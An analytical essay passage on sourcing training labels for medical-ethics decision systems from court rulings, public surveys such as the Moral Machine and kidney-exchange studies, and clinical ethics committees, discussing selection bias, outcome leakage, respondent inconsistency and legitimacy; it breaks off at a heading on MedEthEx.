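On 27 February 2026, a High Court judge decided whether doctors in Manchester could stop ventilating a three-year-old boy known as RN (Theis, 2026, *Manchester University NHS Foundation Trust v RN and Others*). RN was born at 23 weeks with severe damage to his brain and brain stem, and had spent his whole life in hospital. His parents visited every day and opposed the hospital's application. The independent guardian who represented him in court supported it.

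A developer would first record the question the court was asked. The hospital wanted permission to withdraw ventilation and approval of its palliative care plan. The parents wanted RN to have a tracheostomy, a surgical opening in the neck for a breathing tube, and eventually to go home on a portable ventilator. But no centre at a national advisory meeting was willing to offer this kind of long-term ventilation, and English courts cannot order doctors to act against their professional judgment. The dataset therefore needs a field for the options that were on offer.

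Nobody disputed that RN could feel pain. Staff had to suction his airway every 30 to 60 minutes, and as often as every 15 minutes during infections. He had increasingly frequent and severe attacks of painful muscle stiffening, and the drugs that relieved them also made him less aware of his parents' comfort. His parents said that he recognised them and watched videos on a tablet. The nurses had seen him settle in his parents' arms and react to loud noises, but the clinical records did not support the parents' other observations. Theis treated recognition as a possibility, which cannot be recorded in a yes-or-no field. Separate fields for the parents' and the staff's reports would preserve the disagreement.

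The legal test was RN's best interests. To apply it, the judge starts from the child's assumed point of view and considers medical, emotional, sensory and other matters. There is a strong presumption in favour of preserving life, but it can be outweighed if the pleasures of that life are small enough and its pain and other burdens great enough. The doctors' assessment does not bind the judge. The parents' observations count as evidence, but their wishes count only insofar as they show the value of the relationship to the child. Theis called the balancing objective but "not a mathematical exercise". Her judgment lists the considerations without giving their weights, so a developer would have to estimate the weights from many rulings.

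Finally, she found that continuing life-sustaining treatment was not in RN's best interests and made the declarations that the hospital had asked for.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Court and date | High Court, Family Division, 27 February 2026 |
| Question | May the hospital withdraw ventilation and give palliative care? |
| Options on offer | Continue ventilation in hospital; withdraw it |
| Main facts | Feels pain; will not improve; may recognise his parents |
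| Legal test | The child's best interests |
| Withdrawal lawful? | 1 |
| Continued ventilation lawful? | 0 |
| Withdrawal morally right? | Blank |

The two legal entries follow from a single finding. In a 2013 Supreme Court case that Theis relied on, Baroness Hale explained that courts ask whether giving the treatment, rather than withdrawing it, is in the patient's interests. If giving it is not, doctors may lawfully withdraw it and may not lawfully continue it.

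The last entry stays blank because the court did not answer that question. Someone who believes that life must be preserved whatever the pain can accept that the order is lawful and still think it wrong. Someone else might agree with the order for a reason the court did not rely on, such as another child's need for the intensive-care bed. Theis weighed the parents' right to family life and their religious beliefs, but treated RN's welfare as the paramount consideration. The same facts could lead to a different answer under a moral theory that gives the family's interests equal weight.

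### Legal factors with no moral counterpart

Some court orders do not address the treatment. Robert Barnor, aged 68, had irreversible brain damage after a series of strokes, and his doctors decided to stop dialysis. His daughter, Lesley Townsend, asked for permission to bring the matter to the Court of Protection, which deals with adults who cannot make their own decisions. On 17 February 2026 the judge, Theis, refused permission, reasoning that the doctors were no longer offering dialysis, so the court had no option to consider.

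The Court of Appeal reversed her decision a week later. Baker (2026) gives the reasons in *Townsend v Epsom and St Helier University Hospitals NHS Trust* and records that Barnor died on 27 February, before any judge had decided whether dialysis was in his interests. The labels "stop dialysis" for the first order and "continue dialysis" for the second would both be wrong, because the orders decided only whether his daughter could bring the case.

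The standard of proof in civil courts can hide how uncertain a fact is, because these courts generally treat a fact as established once it is more likely than not. A 55% chance that a patient is aware can therefore produce the same finding as a 99% chance, although the difference might matter a great deal to someone deciding what is right.

The label also depends on where the patient lives. *When 'Sanctity of Life' and 'Self-Determination' clash* explains that English judges apply the best-interests test, while in many other jurisdictions the question is what the patient would have decided. The English test for adults includes their past and present wishes, values and beliefs, but the Mental Capacity Act 2005 does not state how much weight these have against the sanctity of life, and judges have worked that out case by case.

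Meier and colleagues rejected court rulings as training data for METHAD because law and ethics do not always coincide and verdicts depend on factors irrelevant to medical ethics. In Ontario, anyone deciding for an incapable patient must follow a wish that the patient expressed while capable and aged 16 or over, if it applies to the circumstances. *Ethical failings of CPSO policy and the health care consent act* objects that the rule applies even if the patient did not understand what they were wishing for or did not express the wish consistently, and that it leaves out the patient's current medical condition. If these objections are right, some labels that accurately reflect Ontario law are poor moral labels.

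Old rulings may apply a different test from recent ones, even when the test has the same name. According to *Best interests, benefit, will and preference*, English courts once judged a patient's best interests by whether the doctor had followed generally accepted practice. Over three decades, the test expanded to include emotional and social benefit and the patient's own views. A model trained on rulings from the whole period would learn a mixture of the two standards.

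A ruling can also go out of date when the patient's condition changes. In January 2024 a judge allowed doctors to limit some future treatments for NR, a severely disabled four-year-old. Within weeks NR had septic shock again, and the hospital applied to withdraw life support altogether. In *Re NR (A Child)*, Poole (2024) had to consider the new application on new evidence. If the dataset has one row per patient, the developer must discard one of the two decisions or combine answers to different questions.

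### Which disputes reach a judge

Even perfectly coded rulings would give a distorted picture of hospital practice, because most disagreements never reach a court. The best-known account of this problem is Priest and Klein's *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), which is about ordinary lawsuits. Klerman and Lee set out its model in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*.

Imagine all disputes arranged along a line according to how badly the defendant behaved. Beyond a certain point, the plaintiff wins. Both sides know where that point is, but each makes some error in judging where their own case lies. The plaintiff estimates the chance of a plaintiff's victory as Pp, and the defendant estimates it as Pd. They go to trial only if:

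Pp − Pd > (C − S) / J

J is the sum at stake, C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial and S is their combined cost of settling. A case goes to trial only if the plaintiff rates the plaintiff's chance of winning higher than the defendant does, by enough to justify the extra cost of a trial.

Suppose, with invented figures, that J is £100,000, C is £30,000 and S is £10,000. The parties then go to trial only if their estimates differ by more than 20 percentage points. In Klerman and Lee's illustration, a plaintiff who places the case exactly at the dividing point estimates a 50% chance of winning. A defendant who places it one standard deviation lower estimates that chance at 16%, so the gap is 34 points and they go to trial. If both place the case two standard deviations further down the line, their estimates are about 2.2% and 0.1%, so the gap is only about two points and they settle.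 Trials therefore contain an unusually high share of close cases.

Klerman and Lee conclude that a large body of evidence supports the claim that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes. The selection model's more famous prediction, that plaintiffs will win about half of trials under certain conditions, has only modest support. Chang found strongly suggestive evidence for the model in about half a million Taiwanese observations. By contrast, *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (2018) found that settlements and court awards in New York were very similar. This might mean that selection there is small, but the paper shows that models with selection can also explain the data.

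The economic model fits treatment disputes only loosely. Families and doctors can compromise on a second opinion or another week of treatment, but they have no sum of money to divide. RN's father did not appear to be calculating his chances of winning when he told the court that he would not give up hope that his son would get better.

Selection in treatment cases still seems hard to avoid, partly because the law creates it. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Is there space for clinical decision-making in relation to incapacitated adults?* reproduces the principles in *Townsend*, under which doctors can withdraw life support without a court if everyone agrees that it no longer serves the patient's interests. If they cannot resolve a disagreement, the case should go to court. An older rule, described in *An Assessment of the Court's Role*, required a court declaration before doctors withdrew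 feeding from patients in a permanent vegetative state, even if the family agreed. Datasets from the two periods would therefore contain different kinds of family. 39 Essex Chambers' *Townsend v Epsom and St Helier University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2026) predicts that the decision will bring many more disputes to court, so the mix of families may change again.

This kind of selection can even reverse what a model learns. Suppose a group of hospitals treats 1,000 patients who cannot decide for themselves, and 300 of them once said they would never want to live on machines. In 290 of those cases, the relatives and doctors agree to stop life support. The other ten go to court because the relatives disagree about what the patient meant.

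| Treatment stopped (invented data) | Patient had refused machines | Patient's wishes unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases settled by agreement | 290 of 290 | 400 of 660 |
| Cases decided by a court | 5 of 10 (50%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| All cases | 295 of 300 (98%) | 430 of 700 (61%) |

A model trained on the 50 court cases would learn that a patient's earlier refusal of machines makes stopping treatment less likely, although across the hospitals as a whole it makes stopping far more likely. This error can arise even if the judges made no mistakes, because they saw only the refusals that were hard to interpret. More rulings of the same kind would make the model more confident in the wrong pattern. Adding the agreed cases would help, but their labels would record what families and doctors accepted, which is a different target.

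### Patterns in treatment rulings

Published reviews of treatment rulings are small. *Everything has been tried and his heart can't recover…* examined 41 cases from Ontario's Consent and Capacity Board, a tribunal that hears disputes over treatment for people who cannot consent. In all three cases where the medical team used the phrase "do everything", the board supported the team's recommendation to withdraw life-sustaining treatment. Three cases are too few to estimate how often the board sides with doctors.

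The two sides may also argue about different things. *Documentation of best interest by intensivists* cites a sample of 12 board decisions in which relatives often appealed to God or religion and stressed their own values over the patient's, while clinicians concentrated on medical evidence and the likely effects of treatment. Ontario's legal definition of best interests covers the patient's values and the effect of treatment on the patient's condition or well-being. Some families may therefore have lost because they relied on values that the board could not count as the patient's. If so, those rulings would tell a developer little about the moral weight of religious belief.

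In England, Baker expects courts to reject further treatment in many, perhaps most, cases where the treating team and outside experts all consider it inappropriate. RN's case fits this expectation, since the experts his parents had instructed also opposed long-term ventilation. Courts can also side with doctors who want to treat. Garden Court Chambers' *High Court rules decision to implement life-saving treatment plan* describes a 15-year-old who had at times resisted further invasive treatment and whose mother had religious, cultural and personal reservations. The court approved the hospital's request to proceed.

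A program that always sided with the doctors would match the courts' rulings on RN, the 15-year-old and all three "do everything" cases without using any facts about the patients. Developers should report how well this rule scores on their test set. If a trained model barely beats this rule, high agreement with the courts is not evidence that the model has learned to weigh pain against the value of life.

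### What researchers learned from predicting judgments

Another weakness of the facts in RN's table is that they come from the account Theis wrote after the hearing, when explaining her decision. By then she had assessed the conflicting evidence and chosen which details to include. A hospital asking for advice before the hearing would have only the conflicting accounts.

*Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) reports a review by Medvedeva and McBride of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. The review found that only 12 (7%) actually did. Studies that use the text of a final judgment have a problem known as leakage, because the text already contains the verdict the model is supposed to predict.

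*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) measured how much leakage of the outcome into a model's input helps the model predict it. The study used 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. The models received a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts, and predicted a win, a loss or another outcome. The instructions for writing the summaries were designed to keep outcomes out, but human readers still found hints of the outcome in 25.6% of the 1,128 test claims.

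The researchers then identified 200 telltale three-word phrases, such as "claimant failed to", and changed how the best model could use them. The scores below are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the three outcomes equal weight.

| Predictor | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Model with all phrases | 0.623 |
| Same model, with telltale phrases removed from the test cases | 0.609 |
| Model retrained without the telltale phrases | 0.616 |
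| Model trained only on the telltale phrases | 0.561 |
| Legal experts given the same summaries | About 0.51 |

The model given only the telltale phrases outperformed the legal experts, which can't have been due to better legal reasoning. However, retraining without those phrases reduced performance very little, and Watson and colleagues conclude that researchers can still use judgments if they check them for phrases that reveal the ruling.

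That conclusion depends on how many leaks they found. A language model had picked the 200 phrases from a list of 5,000. When a law professor and a doctoral candidate checked a sample of 30 phrases, they agreed on 73%, but the language model matched the professor on only 53%, slightly better than a coin toss. One flagged phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", looks more like part of the name of a claim than a clue to the result. Other clues probably remained in the text, so removing all leakage may lower performance more than the study measured.

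A cleaner method is to use documents written before the decision. Watson and colleagues cite an earlier study of the European Court of Human Rights that did this and found lower performance, although such documents may also lack information that the judges later received. For treatment cases, a developer would need the hospital's application and the witness statements, which are much harder to obtain than published judgments. Failing that, someone who does not know the outcome could summarise only the evidence sections of each judgment. Language models may already have been trained on published judgments, but testing them on rulings issued after their training data ends would reduce this risk.

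Medical developers also have far less material. The Ontario review had 41 cases, compared with tens of thousands of claims in the employment study. A developer who removes the leaks, separates the jurisdictions and drops outdated decisions may have too few rulings left to train a model.

### Questions suited to rulings

Court rulings are better suited to identifying options that a hospital may not lawfully take than to ranking the rest. English law, for instance, lets competent adults refuse treatment even if the refusal is likely to harm them. When such a patient has refused a treatment, a system could remove it from the list of options and leave the choice among the rest to the patient. A few clear rulings are enough to exclude an option, whereas a model that ranks options needs many comparable cases.

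Court rulings can also label questions of procedure. If the 82-year-old woman on the ventilator were in England, and discussion or mediation failed to settle the dispute between her son and her doctors, the hospital could not stop treatment on "clinical" grounds alone. Under *Townsend*, the responsible NHS body should apply to the court. The correct legal label at that stage would be "refer to court" rather than "continue" or "stop".

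Each label needs a jurisdiction, a date and a note of any later appeal. Mental Capacity Law and Policy doubts whether *Townsend* is consistent with an earlier Supreme Court decision that people without capacity cannot demand more than people with it. If a later court narrows the rule in *Townsend*, a developer who has trained a model on it will have to correct the labels and retrain. The correction would be much easier if the developer kept legal limits in a separate list that a lawyer could read and edit.

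## Public surveys as labels

With a survey, a developer can write as many cases as the budget allows and put each one to many people, whereas the number of court rulings is outside the developer's control. The developer also chooses the cases, so they aren't limited to the most stubborn disputes, as court cases are. The resulting labels record public opinion, which researchers usually collect by describing two patients and asking people to choose between them.

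### How a choice becomes a weight

Suppose one kidney is available and two patients need it. A respondent picks patient A or patient B, and the label is 1 for A and 0 for B. The developer then fits this model to the choices:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·(xA − xB)))

Here xA and xB are lists of the patients' features, and w contains one weight for each feature. The expression w·(xA − xB) is the sum of the differences between A's and B's features, each multiplied by its weight. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a large positive sum gives a probability close to 1.

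*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) reports surveys of people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. One group of 100 people proposed patient attributes that ought to affect who gets a kidney, and the most popular were age, health-related behaviour and general health. The researchers gave each of these attributes two values, which makes eight patient profiles and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 people each judged all 28 pairs, for a total of 8,092 choices.

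The researchers calculated a score for each profile from these choices. The favourite profile, a healthy 30-year-old who had one alcoholic drink a month, scored 1. A similar 30-year-old who had five drinks a day before diagnosis scored 0.103, and a healthy 70-year-old who had one drink a month scored 0.070. The natural logarithms of the last two scores, −2.27 and −2.66, can serve as the weights for heavy drinking and old age.

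| Feature | Patient A | Patient B | A − B | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 70 instead of 30 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2.66 | 2.66 |
| Five drinks a day instead of one a month | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2.27 | −2.27 |
| Total | | | | | 0.39 |

The probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.39)), or about 0.60, so the model predicts that 60% of choices will favour the young heavy drinker. If the next respondent picks the older patient, the label is 0, so the prediction was too high. Training then moves the weight for age towards zero and makes the weight for drinking more negative.

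The weights a model learns from survey choices reflect how reliably people choose one patient over another, not how strongly they feel about the choice. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, warn against reading such weights as a measure of how much each patient matters. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, it does not follow that the young patient's life is worth nine times as much to society. If every respondent thought two patients almost equal but leaned slightly towards the younger one, the model would predict that choice with near certainty.

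Freedman and colleagues limited the harm the scores could do by using them only to break ties between plans that gave the same number of people a kidney. In simulations, patients with the most favoured profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the least favoured, whereas the ordinary algorithm matched about 62% of every group. Replacing the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on) hardly changed the results, so the tie-breaking depended almost entirely on how the survey ranked the eight kinds of patient.

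The respondents' ranking affected almost only pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Respondents who thought they were judging age and drinking were mostly affecting people in this group. Freedman and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange.

### The Moral Machine

The largest survey of this type is about self-driving cars. On the Moral Machine website, visitors see a car whose brakes have failed and choose who should die. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The site varied nine factors, including the number of people at risk, their age, their social status and whether they were crossing the road legally.

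Averaged over the other factors, visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than older ones. This preference conflicts with rules that a German ethics commission proposed in 2017, which prohibit any distinction by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues argue that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain why, and should expect a backlash when a car kills children, but they do not conclude that governments should follow the public here.

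Noothigattu and colleagues built a decision system from 18.3 million of the comparisons. They designed it to learn a model of each voter's preferences, merge these models and pick the option that voters as a whole would find least bad. They think such a system can work without ground truth because it needs only people's opinions, not the principles that philosophers have failed to agree on for centuries. That reasoning supports using the system to summarize opinion, but it doesn't show whether the opinions are any good.

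### Crowd judgments in text: Scruples and Delphi

Choices between profiles require a fixed list of features, but people normally describe moral problems in words. In *SCRUPLES*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) collected 32,766 stories from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did, or might do, and ask whether they are in the wrong. Other users gave 626,714 judgments on the stories. They could blame the writer, the other person, everybody or nobody, or say that they needed more information. In one story, the writer had shut the door on a salesperson, and all seven judgments blamed the salesperson.

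Many stories divided readers, so the researchers kept each answer's share of the votes as a soft label. These shares are rough because the median story has only eight judgments. If forum opinion were evenly split, a sample of eight would typically miss the true share by about 18 percentage points.

Liwei Jiang and colleagues used crowd judgments on a larger scale in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), which introduced Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations. A user could type "lying to a friend" and receive a short verdict, but irrelevant wording could change the verdict. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) repeats an example from Delphi's developers, in which the model labeled genocide wrong but labeled it okay "if it creates jobs".

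It is also unclear whose opinions Delphi learned. Jiang and colleagues name four source datasets, while *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) counts five, including Scruples. According to *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), three of the datasets draw all or much of their content from the same Reddit forum. A hospital using such a model would struggle to explain to a patient's family why that forum's users should influence the advice.

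*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, a later study of Delphi, tested which moral theory its answers fit best instead of how often they matched people's judgments. Crowd choices also remain important for training general-purpose language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people typically compare two answers from a model, and developers use their choices to train it to give answers that people prefer. Developers often model these choices with the same pairwise formula used for kidneys.

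### Why ask the public

Surveys have practical advantages over archives. Researchers can change one feature of a case at a time, such as the patient's age, and see how the answers change. They can also have many people judge the same case, or one person judge it twice, and measure how well the answers agree.

There is also a moral argument for surveying the public. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) argue in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* that people have some right to have their values represented in public hospitals because they pay for them. The public may also have valid concerns that experts overlook. In Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's surveys, many people thought that a patient's dependents or record of violent crime should affect who gets a kidney, although most kidney exchanges don't consider either.

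This argument is strongest for people who will bear the consequences. The kidney studies recruited members of the public online, most of whom will never need a transplant. Freedman and colleagues say a real system would need input from patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff. A survey of a thousand mostly healthy adults includes taxpayers and possible future patients, but people already on dialysis could easily make up less than 1% of the sample.

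### When a majority is wiser than its members

Some people hope that a crowd's answer will be better than its members' answers. The Condorcet jury theorem shows that a majority is right more often than a single voter if each voter is right with a probability greater than 0.5 and the voters' mistakes are independent. The probability that the majority is right then approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

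With three voters, the probability that the majority is right is 3p² (1 − p) + p³, the formula used earlier for a panel of three labellers. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time. For 11 voters, the calculation adds the probabilities of exactly 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11 correct answers.

| Each person is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
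|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 75% | 98% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |
| 40% of the time | 25% | 2% |

The bottom row shows the reverse of the top one. If people are wrong slightly more often than right, surveying more of them makes the wrong answer more likely.

The independence of respondents' errors is also doubtful. If a vignette leaves out the prognosis and all 101 respondents wrongly assume that the patient will recover, their answers provide little more evidence than a single answer.

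### Nobody knows which row applies

Schuster and Kilov distinguish two kinds of reason for accepting a system's advice on a disputed moral question. An epistemic reason is a reason to think the advice is correct, like the reason to trust a surgeon or an airline pilot. A political reason comes from a fair procedure, like the reason to accept an election result after voting for the loser. They think either kind would be enough, but that crowdsourced labels provide neither.

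Their argument about epistemic reasons begins with face recognition. Crowd workers label clear photographs, and a model trained on those labels can then identify blurred faces that the workers could not. Similarly, a model might learn patterns from easy moral cases that also hold in hard ones. But developers can test a face recognition model on blurred photographs of people whose identity they know. If it recognises Barack Obama reliably but not the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd, they know where to trust it. Disputed moral cases lack the independent check that McGrath asked for, so nobody can tell whether the crowd's accuracy is 60% or 40%.

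Schuster and Kilov give the example of a society that wrongly favours the young because its culture glorifies youth. If the Moral Machine's respondents came from such a society, their preference for young characters would be a shared error, and collecting another 40 million decisions would not correct it. Schuster and Kilov say only that a person could reasonably think the preference is wrong, and that the survey gives such a person no reason to reconsider.

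Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg offer a partial answer. They do not claim that an AI system could tell people what is really moral. They want to predict what people would say if they were not ignorant, confused or biased, which most people already regard as faults in a moral judgment. They propose a different test for each fault:

- To measure ignorance, researchers give participants different amounts of information and see how their choices change.
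- To detect confusion, they describe patients with three, six or nine features. If someone gives a feature great weight only when there are nine, the extra detail may have confused them.
- To reduce bias, they leave out features such as race and religion, then check whether a model still treats, for example, Black and white patients differently when their other features are the same.

In one example, a surgeon gets a call at 3 a.m. and has minutes to choose who receives a kidney. A model trained on the surgeon's own earlier choices, with their errors corrected, could show what the surgeon would probably decide when rested and informed. If the surgeon's choice differed from the model's prediction, that would be a reason to stop and think, or to call a colleague.

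Developers can check part of this proposal by predicting what informed people would choose, then fully briefing a new group and asking them. Correcting for bias is harder because someone must first decide what counts as bias. Most participants agreed about race, gender and wealth, but they were divided about mental health, criminal records and dependents. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say they have not tested all of these methods. If the methods work, the labels will better reflect people's own values, but a well-informed group with mistaken values would still give mistaken labels.

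### Answering vignettes is not voting

The argument about political reasons concerns procedure. Schuster and Kilov compare a referendum with a survey. Suppose the public is divided over whether past substance abuse should lower a patient's place on an organ waiting list. Before a referendum, people can debate the proposal, and they know what a yes vote will do. In a survey, they choose between invented patients, and a model later extracts from their answers a policy that none of them has seen. They can't debate it beforehand or find out how their answers affected it.

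The kidney simulations illustrate this problem. Respondents' choices mattered mainly for patients whose blood types made them hard to match, and nobody answering the 28 survey questions could have known that beforehand.

A defender of surveys can reply that few medical rules come from a referendum. Freedman and colleagues note that committees set the weights in most kidney exchanges, often by opaque and ad hoc methods. A published survey with published weights could be an improvement. The policy can also be simple enough to discuss. The simulations by Freedman and colleagues depended on the order of eight patient profiles, which fits on one page and could be put to a vote.

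Deliberative panels would answer more of the objection. A few dozen members of the public, often chosen by lot, hear from doctors and patients, discuss the options and recommend a policy. They would know what they were recommending and could explain their reasons to everyone else. A health authority could use a large survey to find where people disagree, ask a panel to settle the rule, and then train the system on labels that follow it.

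However, a panel produces few labels, and most of the people affected don't take part. Discussion can also make the members' mistakes less independent, because one persuasive speaker may mislead the whole group. A panel is therefore more useful for giving a rule political legitimacy than for finding the correct answer. I think this is still the best use of public input in medicine, since a hospital needs a rule that patients can accept even when nobody can prove it correct.

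### Do people give the same answer twice?

Using survey answers as labels assumes that respondents have settled opinions. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people to make the same choices between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They shuffled the order of the patients and features to make the repetition harder to notice. In the larger of their two studies, they analysed 52 people and measured how often each person gave their own more common answer.

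Average consistency was at least 99% for three easy choices and between 86% and 88% for three hard ones. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly consistent across all six. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. They were least consistent when their other answers implied that the two patients were nearly equal.

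These figures limit how accurate a model can be. If someone picks patient A 86% of the time, no model can predict that person's choice with more than 86% accuracy on average. Two of the person's own answers, given on different days, would match only about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). A developer who asks each person only once can't tell whether the 60% in the kidney example means that 60% of people always choose the younger patient or that everyone chooses the younger patient 60% of the time.

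Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the test with a larger group. The 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions changed their answers to repeated questions about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. Models trained on each person's own choices made more mistakes for inconsistent people. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent decision rules both shifted than for those who were stable in both. For the unstable group, predictions usually also got worse over time.

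When a participant's answers change between sessions, it is hard to know which to keep. Some participants relied increasingly on their most important feature in later sessions. If they were tired and taking shortcuts, their early answers are better labels, but if they had worked out what they really thought, the later ones are. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and need to collect people's reasons too.

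### Who answers

The analysis included only 404 of the 1,410 participants in that study, or 29%. People who return for three sessions and pass every attention check are probably more careful than average, so the real instability may be higher.

The Moral Machine has a different problem, because its visitors chose to play what its creators call a "serious game". Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, asks whether players take it seriously, what happens when they get bored and whether they know that researchers will use their answers. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* found that only 51,122 of the 1.3 million respondents in a dataset, about 4%, had answered all 13 dilemmas.

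Awad and colleagues found that the main preferences pointed in the same direction for men and women, richer and poorer people, and religious and less religious people. This makes it less likely that an unusual mix of players produced the preference for saving the young. But the comparison covers only the 492,921 people who filled in an optional questionnaire. It leaves out people who would never visit such a website, and they might answer differently.

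A larger sample doesn't fix a survey that underrepresents some groups. If few older people answer, a million more answers from young people will only measure young people's opinions more precisely. Developers can give more weight to the underrepresented groups, but this helps only if the few older people who answered have similar views to those who didn't.

### What a choice leaves out

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews in which 20 members of the public explained how they chose which patient should get a kidney. Ten used thresholds or other rules that can't be expressed as one fixed weight per feature. Some cared whether a patient had any children but not how many. Others counted time on the waiting list only after about five years, because they had heard that patients on dialysis live five to ten years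 on average.

Weights also changed with context. One participant gave more importance to waiting time when the patients were otherwise similar. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's test for confusion might flag this person because the weight of one feature depends on the others, but they admit that confusion is hard to tell apart from reasonable sensitivity to context. A developer who "corrected" the answer could delete a sensible moral view.

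Participants can also make the same choice for different reasons. Some counted heavy drinking against a patient because they thought the patient would take worse care of the new kidney. Others held the patient responsible for past behaviour. If new evidence showed that former heavy drinkers do just as well after a transplant, the first group should change their answers, but the second group would not need to. Both groups gave the same labels, so a model trained on those labels could not learn which answers should change.

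Four of the 20 changed their minds while explaining themselves, and six expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence. Several wanted more information about the patients and said it might change their decision. An ordinary survey would have recorded a firm choice from each of them. Adding "I need more information" as an option, as in the Reddit forum, would at least show which descriptions have too little detail.

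### Can a survey carry a clinical case?

Critics could go further and argue that no survey can contain enough detail to guide a real decision. Someone writing a vignette about RN, the boy in Manchester, could state that he recognised his parents, that he didn't, or that nobody was sure, and each version might produce a different majority answer.

Longer descriptions help only up to a point. In Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, five features produced 5.76 million possible pairs of patients, and each participant judged at most 600. Every added feature multiplies the number of pairs and gives respondents more to keep in mind. With full case histories, surveys would lose much of the scale that made them attractive.

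The objection is weaker for rules about groups of patients. A kidney exchange has to rank thousands of people by facts in its database, such as age and waiting time. Survey respondents who see only those facts are therefore judging from roughly the same information as the algorithm. Public opinion also has more authority here, because kidneys are scarce and giving one to a patient means another goes without.

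Surveys often leave out the details that matter most to a treatment decision about one person, and the public has little standing to make that decision. A survey could measure public support for limiting ventilation to four weeks when the chance of recovery is below 5%. But even if 90% of respondents said they would want those four weeks themselves, their answers would not establish whether a particular 82-year-old woman would have wanted them.

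## Decisions of ethics committees and ethicists as labels

A clinical ethics committee discusses one patient at a time, often while the doctors are still deciding what to do. If the woman on the ventilator were its patient, the members, unlike survey respondents, could ask her doctors about her chance of waking and ask her son what she used to say about being kept alive by machines.

Hospital ethics committees have existed in the United States since the 1970s. Norway started with committees at three hospitals in 1996 and now requires one in every hospital trust. A national mandate makes their work fairly uniform.

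### How a committee handles a case

According to the University of Oslo's *Manual for working in a Clinical Ethics Committee in secondary health services*, Norwegian committees have 7 to 12 members, who should include at least two doctors and two nurses from different wards. The mandate also calls for a layperson or patient representative, someone who knows medical ethics and someone who knows health law. The hospital director appoints the members. *It scares me to know that we might not have been there!* reports that every committee also has a hospital chaplain.

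Anyone may bring a case, though hospital staff bring most of them. Many committees then follow a six-step method. The entries below are invented.

| Step | Possible entry for the woman on the ventilator |
|---|---|
| Identify the ethical problem | Is a small chance of waking worth more weeks of intensive care? |
| Establish the facts | About a 5% chance of waking, on one neurologist's estimate; no advance directive |
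| Identify the people involved and their interests | The woman, her son, the staff, perhaps a patient who needs the bed |
| Find the relevant values, similar cases and legal limits | Her autonomy; avoiding distress; how the hospital handled a similar dispute |
| List possible actions | Continue; stop; get a second opinion; ask her family doctor about her values |
| Weigh these points and try to reach a conclusion | Continue for a week, get a second opinion, then meet the son again |

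The first step can expose a value judgment that looked like a medical fact. In the manual's example, a doctor calls treatment of a critically ill patient pointless, and the discussion shows that the doctor considers life with a serious disability worse than death. A similar method from Nijmegen has four steps. According to *The Care Dialog*, participants usually bring in the four principles at the third step, when they assess the arguments.

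The minutes should follow the six steps and state who contacted the committee, why, and who attended. The University of Oslo suggests sending a draft to all attendees so they can point out omissions. The committee's advice is not binding, because the treating physician makes the decision. The committee may also conclude that several courses of action are acceptable, or give no advice at all. Clinicians sometimes assume that a committee approved their plan because it didn't clearly object, and a developer labeling cases from the minutes could easily make the same mistake.

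### Advantages over courts and surveys

People who refer a case to an ethics committee or ethicist typically want to know what they should do for this patient, and they would ask a decision-support system the same question. Court rulings and surveys fit that question less closely.

Committees also work with far more detail. Magelssen, Karlsen and Thoresen (2021), in *Establishing Clinical Ethics Committees in Primary Care*, followed four new committees in Norwegian municipalities and found that their discussions lasted 81 minutes on average. In that time a nurse can describe how the patient reacts to being moved, a lawyer can rule out an unlawful option, and someone from outside the hospital can question a habit that the staff no longer notice. Members can correct each other's mistakes before anyone writes down a conclusion.

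The drawback is that committees handle few cases. Magelssen, Pedersen and colleagues (2019), in *The importance of systematic deliberation and stakeholder presence*, studied 19 of Norway's 38 hospital committees for a year. Those 19 held 101 consultations, so at the same rate all 38 would hold roughly 200 a year. Only 34 of the 64 consultations they could analyse concerned a decision still to be made about an individual patient, so perhaps 100 a year would suit a system that advises on treatment.

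### MedEthEx: an ethicist's answers as labels

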